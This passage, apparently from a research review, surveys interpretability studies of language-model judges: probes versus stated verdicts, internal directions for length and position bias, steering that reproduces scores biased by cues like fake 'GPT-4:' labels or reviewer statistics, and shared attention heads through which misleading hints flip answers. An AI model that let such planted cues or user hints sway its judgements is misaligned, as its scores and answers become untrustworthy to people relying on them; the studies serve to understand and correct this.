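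Across eight benchmarks, the better length alone predicted the human labels, the larger the probes' advantage over the verdicts tended to be (a rank correlation of .90). On two tasks where models scored one answer at a time, probes had no advantage. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) likewise cites evidence that the gap between internal states and answers is near zero on multiple-choice knowledge tests. These findings do not support the assumption that a model usually represents a better judgement than it gives.

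Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a probe can decode the human preference and that changing internal states changes the verdict. They leave open the separate question of whether the model used the decoded information to reach its verdict. The distinction matters in practice because the layers where information is easiest to read may not be those where it first affects the verdict. Patching could change the verdict starting about 58 per cent of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable only at about 91 per cent.

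Some internal features match cues that researchers had identified from outside the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction for answer length, and removing it changed their measure of length bias from .41 to −.11. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced the preference for one position by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for random heads. But removing the length direction did not bring the verdicts closer to human labels, so stopping a model from using a bad cue does not necessarily make it use a better one.

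Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did the same for seven cues that should not affect a score, such as the label "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before an answer, or a claim that 92 per cent of reviewers found it helpful. In three open-weight models, the biased inputs shifted the internal states in directions specific to each type of cue. Steering along these directions reproduced the biased scores on neutral answers, and steering the other way restored normal scores on biased ones. Steering by the same amount in random directions had about a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that the directions are sufficient to control the bias, but do not claim that the bias normally works through them.

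The match partly results from the method, because Xu and colleagues chose the cues first and then derived the directions from cases where a cue had clearly changed the score.

Different cues can also affect a model's answer through the same internal components. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four kinds of misleading hint in multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion and a false earlier answer attributed to the model. They restored the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the hint. In three of the five models they tested, this reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the answers that the hints had changed, while restoring random sets of heads reversed at most 8 per cent. The hints worked largely through the same components, although researchers usually treat them as separate biases. This is compatible with the distinct directions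 that Xu and colleagues found, since cues could have separate representations and still affect the answer through shared components.

Gupta and colleagues also found the relevant heads in base models. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in a chat format. As in Laubrock's training study, a little training changed how existing representations affected the answer. But the heads had only a modest effect on free-form answers, so the result may not extend to a written assessment of a person.

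### Warmth, trust and blame

Evidence on social judgements is thinner. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) trained probes to detect impressions of warmth and competence, and the best were more accurate than the models' own answers to direct questions, though choosing the best of many layers favours the probes. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) found that three families of models represent how trustworthy a text seems, and that this representation is related to fairness and certainty, which also matter to people. Neither paper shows that a model uses these representations when it judges someone.

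*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to tracing a judgement. It studies how models assign responsibility and blame. It uses probes to find the dimensions that people consider according to psychological theory, then examines how these dimensions influence the models' verdicts. It reports that their influence is consistent with the theory. However, the probes were trained on labels for those same dimensions, so they could not have found one outside the theory.
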